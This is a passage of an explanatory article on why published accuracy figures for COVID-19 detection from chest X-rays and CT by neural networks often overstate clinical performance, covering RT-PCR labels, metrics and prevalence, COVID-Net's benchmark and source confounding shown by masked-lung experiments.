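# Why reported accuracy for COVID-19 detection by neural networks often overstates performance

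## How a COVID-19 classifier is trained, tested and scored

A COVID-19 classifier is a computer program that classifies a recording of a person's body, most often a chest X-ray, as COVID-19 or not. Researchers have built hundreds of them since early 2020. Nearly all are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Most of the early models learned from public collections of images, as Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues noted in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (August 2020).

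In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) write that reported accuracies for X-ray models are often far above 90%, and suspect that bias in the data inflated many of them. In a September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Caliman-Sturdza found that models were highly accurate on the studies' own data but were rarely tested on data from other sources.

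A score of 97% can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to how the program would perform in a clinic. Understanding why requires knowing where the images and labels come from and what the 97% is a percentage of.

### Why X-rays, CT scans and coughs

The standard test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction). A nurse swabs the nose or throat, an enzyme converts any viral RNA on the swab into DNA, and repeated heating and cooling copies that DNA until there is enough to detect. In early 2020 laboratories ran short of kits and chemicals. Cohen, Morrison and Dao, who started the first public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, gave the shortage as one reason for wanting a tool that could sort patients without a swab (*COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, 2020). Hospitals in China were already using computed tomography (CT), which produces a stack of cross-sectional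 X-ray images, or slices, of the chest. China's national treatment protocol listed chest imaging as an important means of diagnosis (Yang, He and colleagues, *COVID-CT-Dataset*, 2020).

Early clinical reports made CT look better than the swab. *Role of Chest Computed Tomography* describes a study by Fang and colleagues of 51 patients, in which the first swab was positive in 36 (about 70%) and the scan was abnormal in 98%. In Ai and colleagues' study of 1,014 patients in Wuhan, the scan was positive in 97% of the 601 patients with a positive swab, but also in 75% of those with a negative swab, as *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* reports. If the swab is taken as the truth, CT cleared only a quarter of the uninfected patients. *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR* pooled 60 studies with 5,744 patients and found that CT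 flagged 87% of infected patients and cleared 46% of uninfected patients.

A radiologist at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, whom Yang and colleagues consulted, explained that a scan can show viral pneumonia but not which virus caused it. At the height of an outbreak nearly all viral pneumonia is COVID-19, so diagnosing COVID-19 from a scan is usually right, but after the outbreak it no longer is. Between March and May 2020 five radiology societies advised doctors not to diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays or CT alone. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same X-ray collection, summarises that advice.

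Staff can wheel a portable X-ray machine to the bedside and clean it easily afterwards, and a standard chest film delivers about 0.02 millisieverts of radiation, compared with about 7 for a chest CT. Many places, especially in developing countries, lack people to read the images, and Siddiqi and Javaid (2024), in *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, give this shortage as a main argument for automating the task. Coughs are even easier to collect, because a person can record one at home on a phone, with no scanner and no contact with staff.

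### The swab as the truth

A COVID-19 classifier is trained on one set of labelled examples and scored on another, and the labels usually come from RT-PCR. RT-PCR is a sensible choice because nearly all its errors are missed infections, not false positives. Among the hospital patients in *Sensitivity of RT-PCR testing of upper respiratory tract samples for SARS-CoV-2*, a first swab gave essentially no false positives but detected only 82.2% of infections. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 34 studies with 12,057 confirmed patients, reports that a first swab misses 13% of infections, with results from individual studies ranging from 1.8% to 58%.

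How often a swab misses an infection depends heavily on the day it is taken. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* estimates, from only 60 people, that swabs miss 34% of infected people on the day symptoms begin and 11% four days later. Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*, also found that throat swabs do worse than swabs from deep in the nose. In *BIMCV COVID-19+*, de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020) illustrate their Spanish collection with a patient whose X-ray on 17 March 2020 made the radiologist suspect COVID-19. His swabs were negative on 17 and 18 March and positive on 20 March.

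In a study that relied on a single swab, that man would be counted as uninfected. Suppose 100 infected patients each have one swab and 82 test positive. The other 18 would go into the negative group, and a classifier that correctly recognised all 100 would be scored as having 18 false alarms. Errors in the reference can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Control images from before the pandemic avoid this problem, but they have the drawback of usually coming from different hospitals and machines.

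### The usual recipe

An image network with millions of weights can memorise a few hundred X-rays instead of learning what they have in common, which is called overfitting. The standard remedy is transfer learning. Researchers take a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, typically from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They replace its last layers, which choose among the photograph categories, with new ones that classify images as COVID-19 or not, and continue training on the medical images. They hope the network's ability to pick out edges and textures carries over to lung images. According to *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (Caliman Sturdza, Filip and colleagues, 2025), this became the default approach because large COVID-19 collections did not exist.

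Yang and colleagues applied this procedure to CT slices. They used two common networks, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-50, both pre-trained on ImageNet, and resized every slice to 480 by 480 pixels. Because the training set was small, they added variety by randomly cropping, mirroring, brightening and darkening the images. They divided the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a test set for the final score. With 349 COVID-19 slices to learn from, DenseNet-169 classified 79.5% of the 341 test images correctly, compared with 57.8% when it had only a random 118 of those slices. The team then gave the network outlines of the lungs and diseased areas, added another round of pre-training, and reached 89% accuracy. Their radiologist thought that level of performance was good enough for clinical use.

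Many studies used a simpler method, pooling all the images, shuffling them and holding some back for testing. In *SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset*, Soares, Angelov and colleagues used 80% of their 2,482 slices for training and 20% for testing, and reported an accuracy of 97.38%. Those slices came from 120 people, about 21 each, so shuffling individual slices would put images of the same lungs in both the training and test sets.

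### What the scores count

A classifier gives each image a number, say between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the image resembles the COVID-19 examples. If the number is above a set value, called the decision threshold, the program answers "COVID-19". Once the threshold is fixed, every test case falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, infected and flagged), false negatives (FN, infected and missed), true negatives (TN, uninfected and cleared) and false positives (FP, uninfected but flagged). The common scores are ratios of the counts in these groups.

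- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP), the share of all answers that are right
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of infected people whom the model flags
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of uninfected people whom it clears
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right

Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity, or leaves it where it was, and does the reverse to specificity. The AUC (area under the curve, the curve being sensitivity plotted against false alarms at every threshold) sums up the whole range in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen infected case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one:

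AUC = (pairs in which the infected case scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one infected and one uninfected case)

Suppose two infected people score 0.9 and 0.6 and two uninfected people score 0.7 and 0.2. The infected person scores higher in three of the four infected-uninfected pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can be fairly high even when many of the classifier's answers are wrong. The DenseNet-169 that got 57.8% of its answers right, on a test set split almost evenly between the two classes, had an AUC of 0.75.

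Accuracy and positive predictive value also depend on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease. In most papers' test sets, it is near half. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the test set contains 500 infected and 500 uninfected people. The model correctly flags 475 infected people and wrongly flags 25 uninfected people. Its accuracy is 95%, and so is its positive predictive value, because 475 of the 500 people it flags are infected.

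Now give the same model 1,000 people of whom 5% are infected. There are 50 infected people and it flags about 48 of them. There are 950 uninfected people and it flags 5% of those, which is also about 48. Half of the alarms are false. The model is no worse than before, and its accuracy is still 95%, but so is the accuracy of a program that tells everybody they are healthy. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

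The radiologist's remark about CT during and after an outbreak describes this formula in words. In the meta-analysis of 60 CT studies, 69% of positive results were correct. At 5% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure would be about 8%.

A score from a small test is also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For a proportion p observed in n cases, Wilson's interval is

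[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

Caliman Sturdza and colleagues mention a study by Narin and colleagues with 50 COVID-19 and 50 normal X-rays, in which the best network reached 98% accuracy. If that means 98 correct answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 93% to 99.4%. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval extends down to 84%.

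The formula for the confidence interval assumes that cases are independent, and images of the same patient are not. It gives an interval of 75% to 83% for the 79.5% that Yang and colleagues measured on 341 slices. But all 173 COVID-19 slices in that test came from four patients, and the team notes that slices from one patient look very similar. If each patient counts as one case, a model that recognised all four would have a sensitivity of 100%, with an interval reaching down to 51%. Four patients seem too few to judge whether a model is fit for clinical use.

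### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses held-back data from the same source as the training data. External validation uses data from a source not used to build the model, such as another hospital. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. *Machine learning for medical imaging* says internal testing is common practice but objects to it because the test data should match the patients on whom doctors would use the model, and a random part of the training pool matches only that pool.

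Some tests fall between a random split of one dataset and a test on independently collected images. Cohen and colleagues, in their longer paper, warn that their own X-ray collection is too biased and unbalanced to serve as an ordinary benchmark. They suggest holding out one continent at a time, and they kept each research group and image source on only one side of the split. This is stricter than a random split, although one team still selected all the images.

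### The public collections

Six image collections recur in this literature. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the large American collection, which grew into ChestX-ray14. Kermany (2018) published the collection of children's X-rays in *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*.

| Collection | Origin | Size | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
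| Cohen GitHub collection | Websites and journal articles, 26 countries | 679 frontal X-rays, 468 with COVID-19 (September 2020) | 412 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, United States | 112,120 frontal X-rays, none with COVID-19 | More than 30,000 |
| Kermany child X-rays | Women and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China | More than 5,000 X-rays, none with COVID-19 | Children aged 1 to 5 |
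| BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 11 hospitals in the Valencia region, Spain | 2,265 X-ray and 163 CT studies (first release) | 1,311, all infected |
| COVID-CT | Figures in preprints; controls from other databases | 349 COVID-19 and 463 other CT slices | 216 with COVID-19 |
| SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset | Hospitals in São Paulo, Brazil | 1,252 COVID-19 and 1,230 other CT slices | 60 infected, 60 with other lung disease |

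The datasets use different evidence to label an image as COVID-19. The Valencia team included patients with a positive RT-PCR or antibody test. Cohen and colleagues checked the clinical notes for mention of a confirmed test; they count 281 people with COVID-19, of whom 182 have a recorded positive RT-PCR. Yang and colleagues used figure captions, and the text of the preprint where a caption was unclear. The original paper on the São Paulo slices does not explain how doctors established infection, but *A large dataset of real patients CT scans for COVID-19 identification*, which describes a later and larger release, specifies RT-PCR for the 80 infected patients in that release.

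The label "normal" is just as loose. Software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' written reports, and 60,412 of the images carry none of the 14 findings on its list. Those images do not necessarily show healthy people, since NIH (2017) mentioned when announcing the release that many of the patients had advanced lung disease.

The larger problem is that most of the X-ray collections lack either infected patients or enough uninfected ones. The first BIMCV release contains only infected patients, ChestX-ray14 and the Kermany set contain none, and the Cohen collection has very few normal chests. Researchers who wanted both classes in 2020 therefore had to combine collections, and some compared adults with COVID-19 to the Guangzhou children, a faulty control group. When positive and negative cases come from different places, a network can classify them correctly by recognising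 the place, a flaw known as source confounding. BIMCV later added controls, and *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) lists 4,899 positive and 5,242 negative subjects.

The CT test set of Yang and colleagues has the same flaw. All 173 COVID-19 slices come from one collection, and 164 of the 168 other slices come from a lung cancer collection called LUNA. A program that could tell those two collections apart would classify at least 337 of the 341 images (98.8%) correctly without detecting any sign of disease.

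## COVID-Net and its public X-ray benchmark

In March 2020 Linda Wang and Alexander Wong of the University of Waterloo in Canada released COVID-Net, a neural network that classifies a chest X-ray as normal, COVID-19 or another kind of pneumonia. They also released COVIDx, the set of X-rays they had merged from several collections to train and test it, and other teams began using COVIDx as a benchmark. The project's page, *COVID Net*, links to a talk entitled "How we built COVID-Net in 7 days with Gensynth". The preprint, *COVID-Net* by Wang and Wong (2020), changed as new images came in. A journal article, *COVID-Net* by Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), followed in November and reported the 93.3% accuracy and 91% sensitivity to COVID-19 that later reviews quote.

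### Design and training

Wang and colleagues chose three classes instead of two so that doctors could decide whom to swab first and which treatment to start, since COVID-19 and other infections are treated differently.

They first drew up a prototype by hand, modelled on residual networks, in which extra connections carry a signal past some of the layers and make a deep network easier to train. A program called generative synthesis then searched for better variants. Its generator produces candidate networks, and its inquisitor feeds images to them, records the responses and uses these to adjust the generator. In March, the team's targets for the search were a test accuracy of at least 80% and at most 2.5 billion multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) per image. For the article, the targets were at least 80% for both sensitivity to COVID-19 and positive predictive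 value.

Wang and colleagues divide COVIDx into training and test images and mention no validation set. They do not specify which images the search used to check whether a network met its targets. If it used the test images, the final score comes partly from images that were also used to choose the network.

The search arrived at a repeating block that the team calls PEPX (projection-expansion-projection-extension), which reduces computation. Inside a network, an image has many channels, each recording a different feature. An ordinary layer of 3×3 filters with C input and C output channels needs 9 × C² multiplications per position, because each output channel combines nine neighbouring positions from every input channel. PEPX first uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels and then increase it. It then applies a separate 3×3 filter to each channel, and uses more 1×1 filters to reduce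 the number of channels again and raise it to its final size. With 256 channels, the ordinary layer needs 589,824 multiplications per position, while a PEPX block that goes from 256 channels to 64, 128, 64 and back to 256 needs 50,304, about a twelfth as many.

The team pre-trained the network on ImageNet, then trained it on COVIDx for 22 passes through the data. They cropped the top 8% of every X-ray, where hospitals often print text, and varied the images by shifting, rotating, mirroring, zooming and changing the brightness. Because COVID-19 images were rare, they also balanced the three classes more evenly within each batch (the group of images a network processes before it adjusts its weights).

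### The images in COVIDx

In the March version, the Cohen collection supplied the COVID-19 cases and some other pneumonias. The normal chests and most of the other pneumonias came from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a competition set that the Radiological Society of North America and its partners had drawn from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images. For the article, the team added three more sources of COVID-19 images, two of which it had started itself.

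| Version | Images (patients) | COVID-19 images in training | Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 16,756 (13,645) | 66 | 100 normal, 100 other pneumonia, 10 COVID-19 | 92.4% | 80% |
| April 2020 | 13,800 (13,725) | 152 | 100 normal, 100 other pneumonia, 31 COVID-19 | 92.6% | 87.1% |
| Article, November 2020 | 13,975 (13,870) | 258 | 100 normal, 100 other pneumonia, 100 COVID-19 | 93.3% | 91% |
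| COVIDx8B, March 2021 | 16,352 (15,346) | more than 2,100 | 200 negative, 200 positive | 96.3% | 95.5% |

The April counts follow from the percentages that Wang and Wong report, since 27 of 31 is 87.1% and 214 correct out of 231 is 92.6%. The 2021 accuracy likewise follows from the sensitivity and specificity on the project page.

In March 2020, COVID-Net's training set contained 66 COVID-19 images, 7,966 normal chest X-rays and 8,514 images of other pneumonia. Only ten of the 210 test images showed COVID-19, and an early copy of the project page, *COVID Net* by Wang, Wong and colleagues, shows that those ten came from five patients. With so few COVID-19 images, the test's overall accuracy barely depended on detecting the disease. A network that classified every other X-ray correctly but missed every COVID-19 case would have scored 95.2%, higher than the 92.4% that Wang and Wong reported.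 With 31 COVID-19 test images instead of ten, it would still have scored 86.6%.

A larger test set did not remove source confounding. In the article's version of the benchmark, all the normal X-rays come from the RSNA set, which predates the pandemic, and all the COVID-19 X-rays come from the other four sources. Later tests on images from other hospitals suggested that such models rely on differences between sources.

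### The comparison with VGG-19 and ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues compared their design with two standard networks trained on the same data. VGG-19 is a stack of layers without extra connections, and ResNet-50 is a widely used residual network.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Normal, correct of 100 | Other pneumonia, correct of 100 | COVID-19, correct of 100 | Reported accuracy |
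|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 20.4 | 89.6 | 98 | 90 | 61 | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 97 | 92 | 83 | 90.6% |
| COVID-Net | 11.8 | 7.5 | 95 | 94 | 91 | 93.3% |

The article reports VGG-19's sensitivity to COVID-19 as 58.7%, but a sensitivity measured on 100 images must be a whole-number percentage. Its accuracy and positive predictive value for VGG-19 both imply that the model correctly identified 61 of the 100.

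COVID-Net classified eight more of the 300 X-rays correctly than ResNet-50 did. ResNet-50 got two more of the normal chests right and COVID-Net got two more of the other pneumonias right, which cancel out, so the net lead of eight comes from the COVID-19 images.

It is unclear whether Wang and colleagues put as much effort into the two baselines, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, as into COVID-Net. They trained all three networks on the same cropped and augmented images, but they give the learning rate, number of epochs and batch size only for COVID-Net. They do not report whether they pre-trained the baselines on ImageNet, re-balanced their batches or tuned their settings. Only COVID-Net went through a design search aimed at COVID-19 sensitivity.

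The re-balancing could explain much of the difference between the networks. COVID-19 made up 258 of the 13,675 training images, and a network trained on such a mixture without correction tends to predict the rare class too seldom, whatever its architecture. Each of the three networks raised one false COVID-19 alarm among the 200 other X-rays. With a lower threshold, ResNet-50 might therefore have caught several of the 17 cases it missed and raised only a few more false alarms. The article does not report an AUC, which would help settle this.

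Wang and colleagues credit COVID-Net's lead to the PEPX blocks, a small number of connections between distant layers, and the variety of layer types. Their baselines differ from COVID-Net in all three respects, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped, or whether the training did. They do not report the usual check, which is to remove one feature at a time and retrain. They also did not test a DenseNet, the family they cite as the prime example of long-range connections and the one that Yang and colleagues used on CT slices. The saving in computation is better supported, since it follows from the architecture. COVID-Net needs about a twelfth of the operations of VGG-19 and less than half of those of ResNet-50.

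### How much 31 or 100 images can show

COVID-Net detected 91 of the 100 COVID-19 images (Wilson interval 84% to 95%), and ResNet-50 detected 83 (74% to 89%). These intervals overlap, as do those for accuracy, which are 90% to 96% for COVID-Net and 87% to 93% for ResNet-50. VGG-19's accuracy is clearly lower, with an interval of 78% to 87%. The test therefore supports COVID-Net's lead over VGG-19 but leaves its lead over ResNet-50 in doubt. The overlap does not show that COVID-Net and ResNet-50 are equal, particularly as they classified the same images. A stricter comparison would count the images on which the two networks disagree, but Wang and colleagues do not publish that count.

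There is some evidence that COVID-Net's lead over ResNet-50 is real. The project page lists six COVID-Net models, which correctly classified 277 to 283 of the 300 X-rays in a test set with 100 COVID-19 images, against 272 for ResNet-50. However, three of the six were trained on more COVID-19 images than ResNet-50 was. The six models' sensitivity to COVID-19 ranges from 91% to 96%, and the article's figures match the least sensitive model, so the team does not appear to have picked its best result.

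The April test had 31 COVID-19 images, far too few to detect the eight-point lead in sensitivity that the team later claimed over ResNet-50. The project page lists two models from that stage, with sensitivities of 87.1% and 96.8%, a difference of three X-rays. For the first, which found 27 of the 31, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 95%. That is 24 points wide, three times the claimed lead in sensitivity and about nine times the lead in accuracy. The March test had only 10 COVID-19 images. The smaller of the two models released then found 8, which gives an interval from 49% to 94%, and the larger reached 90% by finding one more.

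Wang and Wong warned that they had few COVID-19 cases and that more would better show how effective the network was. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because the article's 358 COVID-19 images come from only 266 people.

The specificity estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on one false alarm in 200 X-rays without COVID-19. That gives a specificity of 99.5%, with a confidence interval that extends down to 97.2%. The article reports a positive predictive value of 98.9%, on a test set in which a third of the X-rays show COVID-19. If 5% of the patients were infected, the positive predictive value would be about 91% at a specificity of 99.5% and about 63% at 97.2%.

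### One name, several test sets

Two papers can both report "accuracy on COVIDx" but use different images. The number of COVID-19 test images grew from 10 to 31, then to 100 and 200. From January 2021 the team also released versions with two classes, positive and negative, on which random guessing is right half the time instead of a third. In some periods the test images stayed the same while the training set grew, so a newer network could score higher just because it had more training examples.

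Other teams added to the confusion by numbering versions of COVIDx differently from the Waterloo team. In *DeepCOVIDExplainer* (2020), "COVIDx v1.0" means the 13,975 images from the COVID-Net article, and "COVIDx v2.0" means a set that the *DeepCOVIDExplainer* team had enlarged to 15,959 with images from other sources.

The Waterloo team's documents from 2021 give dataset sizes that are hard to reconcile. The project page gives 16,352 X-rays for the data behind the team's new model, COVID-Net CXR-2, while *COVID-Net MLSys* (2021) gives 16,560 for that year's collection. The paper on the new model, *COVID-Net CXR-2*, gives 19,203, yet reports the same sensitivity (95.5%) and positive predictive value (97.0%) as the project page. The collection then grew to 30,386 X-rays in *COVIDx CXR-3* (2022) and 84,818 in *COVIDx CXR-4* (2023).

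Some reviews repeat COVID-Net's reported accuracy without the details needed to interpret it. *Overview of current state of research on the application of artificial intelligence* says COVID-Net reached 93.3% in a test on over 13,800 X-rays, but the test had 300. The larger number is the size of the whole April collection, and the accuracy comes from a later version. *Neural Networks for the Detection of COVID-19 and Other Diseases* cites accuracies of 93.3% for COVID-Net and 90.6% for ResNet-50 as evidence that COVID-Net performs better, but gives no confidence interval for either.

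### An easy test set

A score of 93% is less impressive if almost any network can come close to it. In *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*, Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023) trained networks on COVIDx V9B, the two-class version from November 2021. They used the standard architectures VGG16, ResNet, DenseNet201 and EfficientNetB0, and a small network of their own with five convolution layers. All exceeded 86% accuracy, and the team concluded that the images are easy to classify.

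They give only that lower limit, so the finding does not show how far apart the networks were. They also discuss V9B as if it held CT images, although the project page lists it as X-rays. COVID-Net did badly on their own CT scans, where they kept each patient's slices on one side of the split, but a network designed for X-rays may do badly on CT for many reasons. The V9B result still bears on the claims for COVID-Net's design, because a test on which a five-layer network does well leaves little room to show that another architecture is better.

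Clinical evidence suggests that COVID-19 is not easy to see on an X-ray. *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* (Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in the journal *Radiology* that put the sensitivity of chest X-rays at 69%, well below COVID-Net's 91% and its successor's 95.5%. These higher figures may reflect unusually ill patients in COVIDx, which is plausible for images that came largely from journal articles and websites, or the networks may have picked up something other than the disease.

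### The authors' audit

Wang and colleagues foresaw the second possibility and checked whether COVID-Net was relying on marks outside the body, printed symbols or imaging artefacts. They used GSInquire, the inquisitor from the program that had helped design the network. It probes the finished network with an X-ray and uses the responses to map the areas that were critical to the decision. The article shows such maps for several COVID-19 patients, and the marked areas lie mainly in the lungs. In correctly detected cases they often coincided with signs that radiologists look for, such as the hazy patches called ground-glass opacities. The team concluded that the network was not using improper information.

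For COVID-Net CXR-2, two radiologists, one with over 10 years of experience and the other with over 19, also reviewed selected cases and found the marked areas consistent with their own readings.

The audit is evidence against the crudest errors, such as reading a hospital's lettering, at least in the X-rays that the team shows. It is weaker evidence against source confounding, because such a map shows which areas the network used but not which features it used there. Differences in contrast, sharpness or image compression between two collections affect the lungs as much as the rest of the picture, so a network that recognised the collection could still produce a map centred on the lungs. The article also does not report how many X-rays the team examined or how many had critical areas outside the lungs. Parsarad and colleagues add that such tools explain a model's decisions on one dataset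 and cannot show that the model will work on another.

### Use in hospitals

The project page describes the models as research-stage and not meant for direct clinical diagnosis, and Wang and colleagues call COVID-Net "by no means a production-ready solution". Neither the page nor the article reports that a hospital used the network on patients. *COVID-Net MLSys* describes a system designed for hospital use, in which doctors would see the network's prediction and a severity score in an interface that also generates a report.

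COVID-Net performed poorly on hospital images. Tartaglione and colleagues collected X-rays from patients who came to a Turin hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms in the second half of March 2020. They tested a COVID-Net trained to recognise COVID-19 from the Cohen collection. On 15 images from that collection, it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On 135 images from Turin, 90 of them from infected patients, its sensitivity was 12%, its specificity 98% and its AUC 0.55, which is close to chance. Small sample size cannot explain the drop, since the confidence interval for the Turin sensitivity extends only to about 21%.

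COVID-Net erred in the opposite direction on another collection, COVIDGR-1.0, which has 426 COVID-19 and 426 normal X-rays. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* includes an earlier result in which the network correctly classified 99.3% of the infected patients but only 0.2% of the others, for an accuracy of 49.8%. The two tests may have used different versions of the network, but in each test it put nearly everyone in a single class.

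## Recognising the source of an X-ray with the lungs blacked out

Source confounding could explain why COVID-Net put nearly every patient from a new hospital in one class. Collections of chest X-rays differ in the machines used, the contrast, the shape of the images and the lettering in the corners, and any of these can reveal the source. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how well a network could recognise the collection with very little of the lungs visible.

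### Naming the collection

The experiment used four collections of X-rays: ChestX-ray8, the child X-rays from Guangzhou, 144 frontal X-rays from the Cohen collection, and CheXpert, a set of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford. Only the Cohen collection contained COVID-19 cases. The researchers scaled each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then painted a black square of 300, 270 or 240 pixels a side over the centre. On a square image, the largest covers 69% of the area and the smallest 44%. They then shrank the result to fit AlexNet, a simple network from 2012.

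AlexNet was trained to identify which collection each X-ray came from. The three large collections had their own test images, but the Cohen collection did not, so Maguolo and Nanni divided it into 11 groups, or folds. As far as the records allowed, they kept all the images from one contributing doctor in the same fold, so that the network could not succeed by recognising a hospital from its training images. They trained the network 11 times, each time on ten folds and a sample of the other collections, and tested it on the remaining fold and the other collections' test images.

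The table gives the AUC for each pair of collections. If the images with the lungs blacked out contained no information about their source, every AUC would be about 0.5.

| Pair of collections | 300-pixel square | 270-pixel square | 240-pixel square, contrast equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| ChestX-ray8 and child X-rays | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
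| CheXpert and child X-rays | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Cohen and ChestX-ray8 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Cohen and CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Cohen and child X-rays | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.974 |

With the largest square, AlexNet assigned only 88 of the 144 Cohen images to the right collection. The AUC is still high because it depends on ranking, and images from other collections rarely got a high score for "Cohen". The network labelled about 3% of the ChestX-ray8 images and 3% of the child X-rays as Cohen. The published counts imply that the CheXpert test set had only 33 images, so the figures for CheXpert are less certain than the others.

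### Testing on an unfamiliar control collection

In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni asked whether a stricter test would remove the shortcut. They covered the centre of the images as before but used only two labels, COVID-19 and not COVID-19. They trained AlexNet with controls from two of the three collections and tested it with controls from the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the test controls came from ChestX-ray8, 0.62 when they came from CheXpert and 0.36 when they were the child X-rays.

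The square hides most of the lungs, so these scores don't measure how well a network detects COVID-19. A fair test on such images should give about 0.5, and a score well above or below that means the source still affects the answer. The 0.62, from 33 CheXpert images, is barely distinguishable from guessing, but the 0.36 is too far below 0.5 to be sampling noise.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the network ranks pairs of cases in the wrong order more often than the right one. Suppose two COVID-19 images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two child X-rays score 0.95 and 0.8. The COVID-19 image scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. A network that had learned nothing would not do this consistently, so a network that does must have learned a rule that works on the training data and fails on the new data.

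Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the networks learned to recognise the two control collections, ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert, and to call everything else COVID-19. Images in the Cohen collection have little in common because doctors all over the world contributed them, whereas each of the other collections has a recognisable look. The child X-rays look like neither control collection, so they get high COVID-19 scores, while some of the Cohen images resemble the controls and get low ones. This explanation fits the second experiment, in which the networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19.

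### From the score to the conclusion

The argument against the early studies has four steps.

1. With the centre of an X-ray covered, little evidence of lung disease remains.
2. AlexNet can still tell the collections apart, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.999.
3. In most of the early studies all the COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection and the controls came from others, so the collection gives the label.
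4. A network can therefore score very well in such a study without using any sign of the disease, and its high score is not evidence that it detects the disease.

This problem applies to Narin and colleagues' 98% accuracy. Their 50 COVID-19 X-rays came from the Cohen collection and their 50 normal ones from the child collection, and AlexNet separated those two collections with an AUC of 0.993 under the largest square. Castiglioni and colleagues, who avoided the problem by collecting their own X-rays in Lombardy, reported an AUC of 0.80 on 110 test images, as Maguolo and Nanni note.

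In the first step, the square leaves a rim of the image visible, and COVID-19 often affects the outer parts of the lungs, so some signs of disease may remain. These could explain part of the separation between the Cohen images and the others, but they can hardly explain the 0.999 between ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert, two American collections with no COVID-19 cases.

Maguolo and Nanni's experiment shows that a network can recognise the source of an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, but not whether any published model relied on the source. Those models were trained on whole images, so they may have used the lungs, traces of the source, or both. In their abstract, Maguolo and Nanni conclude that the networks are learning patterns unrelated to COVID-19, which is more than their experiment shows. Finding out which shortcuts a trained model uses requires testing the model itself. The experiment's figures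 also probably understate how recognisable the image collections are, because the black square hides any traces of the source in the middle of the picture, and a more modern network might find more in the rim.

They advised reporting any result obtained with the Cohen collection alongside a baseline that only detects the source. The gap between the two scores would then indicate how much the lungs contribute. They did not do this themselves for a network trained on whole images.

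Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, came closer to testing what whole-image models use. They took 93,203 X-rays from a single collection, PadChest, and trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise five findings, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For all five findings, networks trained on whole images did better on pictures with the lungs removed than on pictures showing only the lungs. Networks trained and tested with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. So a single collection can contain shortcuts too, although some of the fluid may be visible outside the lungs.

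The same test gave quite different results on photographs of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, and with the disc removed the AUC fell to 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. This shows that not every dataset allows a network to score well on blacked-out images.

### Changing the split or the contrast

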